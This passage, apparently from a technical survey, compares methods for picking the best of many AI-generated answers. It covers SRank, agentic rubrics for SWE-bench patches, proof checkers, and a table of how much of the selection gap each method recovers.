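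Merging still depends on judgment, because the model has to decide which parts of each answer to keep, but it also involves problem-solving. A model might ignore the answers it reads and solve the problem again with more effort, so a gain from merging is weak evidence that it can evaluate its own work. The share of the gap that merging closes isn't very informative either, since it could exceed 100%.

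### Running the programs

Running a program shows what it does, which a selector may not be able to work out by reading the code. But without the benchmark's hidden tests, someone still has to decide what the program should do. The model can write its own tests, each with an input and an expected output, but it may get the expected output wrong.

*Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2023) introduces SRank, a method that relies less on the expected outputs. SRank runs 100 programs on inputs that the model wrote and groups programs that give identical outputs. It then scores each group by its own size plus the sizes of the other groups, each weighted by the share of inputs on which the two groups agree.

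Suppose group A has four programs, B has three and C has two. B and C agree on three inputs out of four, and A agrees with each of them on only one. A then scores 4 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 5.25, while B scores 3 + ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2 = 5.5. The method picks a program from B, although a plain vote would choose A. The full version also uses the number of the model's tests that each group passes.

These are the results on HumanEval for two of the models that To and colleagues tested:

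| Selector | Codex-002 | CodeGen-16B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 37.1% | 22.8% |
| Most model-written tests passed | 58.4% | 21.9% |
| Largest group with identical outputs | 59.4% | 40.5% |
| SRank | 69.7% | 43.1% |

The expected outputs in CodeGen's tests were so unreliable that choosing programs by tests passed was slightly worse than choosing at random. The test inputs were still very useful for comparing programs. CodeGen wrote both the programs and the tests, so there was no outside judge, but running the code supplied facts that the model might have got wrong by only reading the code.

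Larger software projects make this harder, because a test has to run inside an existing codebase. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared five selectors on the same 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the code and wrote tests, a reference patch or a checklist. GPT-5 did any judging. The recovered shares follow from their results for patches by Qwen3-32B:

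| Selector | Problems solved | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6% | 0% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 37% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 38% |
| Patch most similar to Claude's own | 35.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5 reads the patch alone | 37.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5 applies Claude's checklist | 40.6% | 63% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 100% |

Tests written by a strong model were barely better for choosing among patches than comparing the patches' text, which requires no model. This is partly because a test helps only if it runs and some patches pass it while others fail. When every patch gets the same result, the choice is random.

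The checklist items cover, for example, whether the patch meets each requirement in the issue and whether it leaves unrelated code alone. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a patch's score is the weighted share of items it satisfies. A patch that meets items with weights of 3 and 2 but fails one with a weight of 1 scores 5/6, so the checklist can separate patches that would get the same test result.

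These checks all come from much stronger outside models, and here too the judge might have done better by writing the answer itself. To judge patches by their similarity to its own, Claude first had to write a complete patch for the problem, and a user could have submitted that patch instead.

### Proof checkers

Reddy M and Karmakar require that a verifier's verdicts track the truth, that checking an answer take much less work than writing one, and that a model trained against the verifier be unable to learn how to get false claims accepted. They argue that only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games currently qualify. Program execution qualifies only to the extent that the tests capture what the program should do.

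A proof checker such as Lean accepts only correct proofs, as long as it has no bugs, so a selector can return the first proof the checker accepts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a correct formal proof, and the checker would identify it. Selected accuracy therefore equals oracle accuracy, so the selection gap is zero.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that came from a search on this scale. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked it. The agents didn't make 10,000 independent attempts at a whole proof, so the calculation above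 doesn't describe their search. But the computer check served the same purpose, because nobody had to trust the agents' own judgment that the final argument was right.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If its definition of a smooth force were slightly too loose, the checker would accept a correct proof of an easier theorem. A proof with an outside force also doesn't show what happens without one. That took a separate proof, which Terence Tao described in November 2026 in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...". The checker also doesn't assess whether a result is interesting or who first had the idea.

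A proof checker can also reject good work. It can't accept a correct ordinary written proof until someone translates it into the checker's language. It also rejects a formal proof that has the right idea but is missing one step, just as it rejects nonsense. The gap of zero therefore applies only to complete formal proofs, even though a pool may also contain correct arguments that haven't been fully formalized.

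For written proofs, the choice again depends on fallible judges. Moshkov and colleagues' search, which won a gold medal at the 2026 Olympiad, ended with up to three finished proofs of each problem. All three versions of their model scored every proof from 0 to 7, and the system submitted the highest-ranked one. A panel like this can decide close cases, but it can't help when all its members miss the same error.

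### Recovered shares compared

The table includes results from this section and earlier ones. "Own" means the model judged its own answers or used its own probabilities, and "outside" means other models or programs made the choice. Voting is separate because it involves no judgment of individual answers.

| Answers | Selector | Kind | Recovered share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, 100 programs | Mean log-probability | Own | 17% to 27% | Chen and colleagues |
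| Llama 3.3 70B, 100 answers | Self-verification | Own | −6% to −1% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 command-line attempts | Separate ratings | Own | 28% | Suvarna and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2, 32 command-line attempts | Separate ratings | Own | 74% | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 100 answers | Most common answer | Vote | 16% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Six reasoning models, 32 AIME answers | Most common answer | Vote | 64% | Park and colleagues |
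| GPT-5.5, 5 command-line attempts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Outside | 38% | Kwok and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 command-line attempts | GLM-5.2 | Outside | 53% | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, 16 patches | Tests written by Claude | Outside | 38% | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, 16 patches | Claude's checklist | Outside | 63% | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 answers | Weaver, small verifiers | Outside | 45% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
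| Llama 3.3 70B, 100 answers | Weaver | Outside | 74% to 82% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Complete formal proofs | Proof checker | Outside | 100% | By definition |

Only rows that share a pool are strictly comparable. When GLM-5.2 judged attempts at the same 100 tasks by three different authors, its recovered share ranged from 53% to 74% depending on the author. A larger pool usually lowers the share, because it raises the oracle's score more than the selector's. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions have the same effect.

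The starting point can matter even more. Ribeiro and Devanbu ranked Qwen's ten programs for each problem by the model's internal states. A perfect choice among the ten would have solved 95.9% of the problems. The ranking closed 66% of the gap between a random pick and that perfect choice, but none of the gap measured from the single low-temperature program that a user would otherwise have received.
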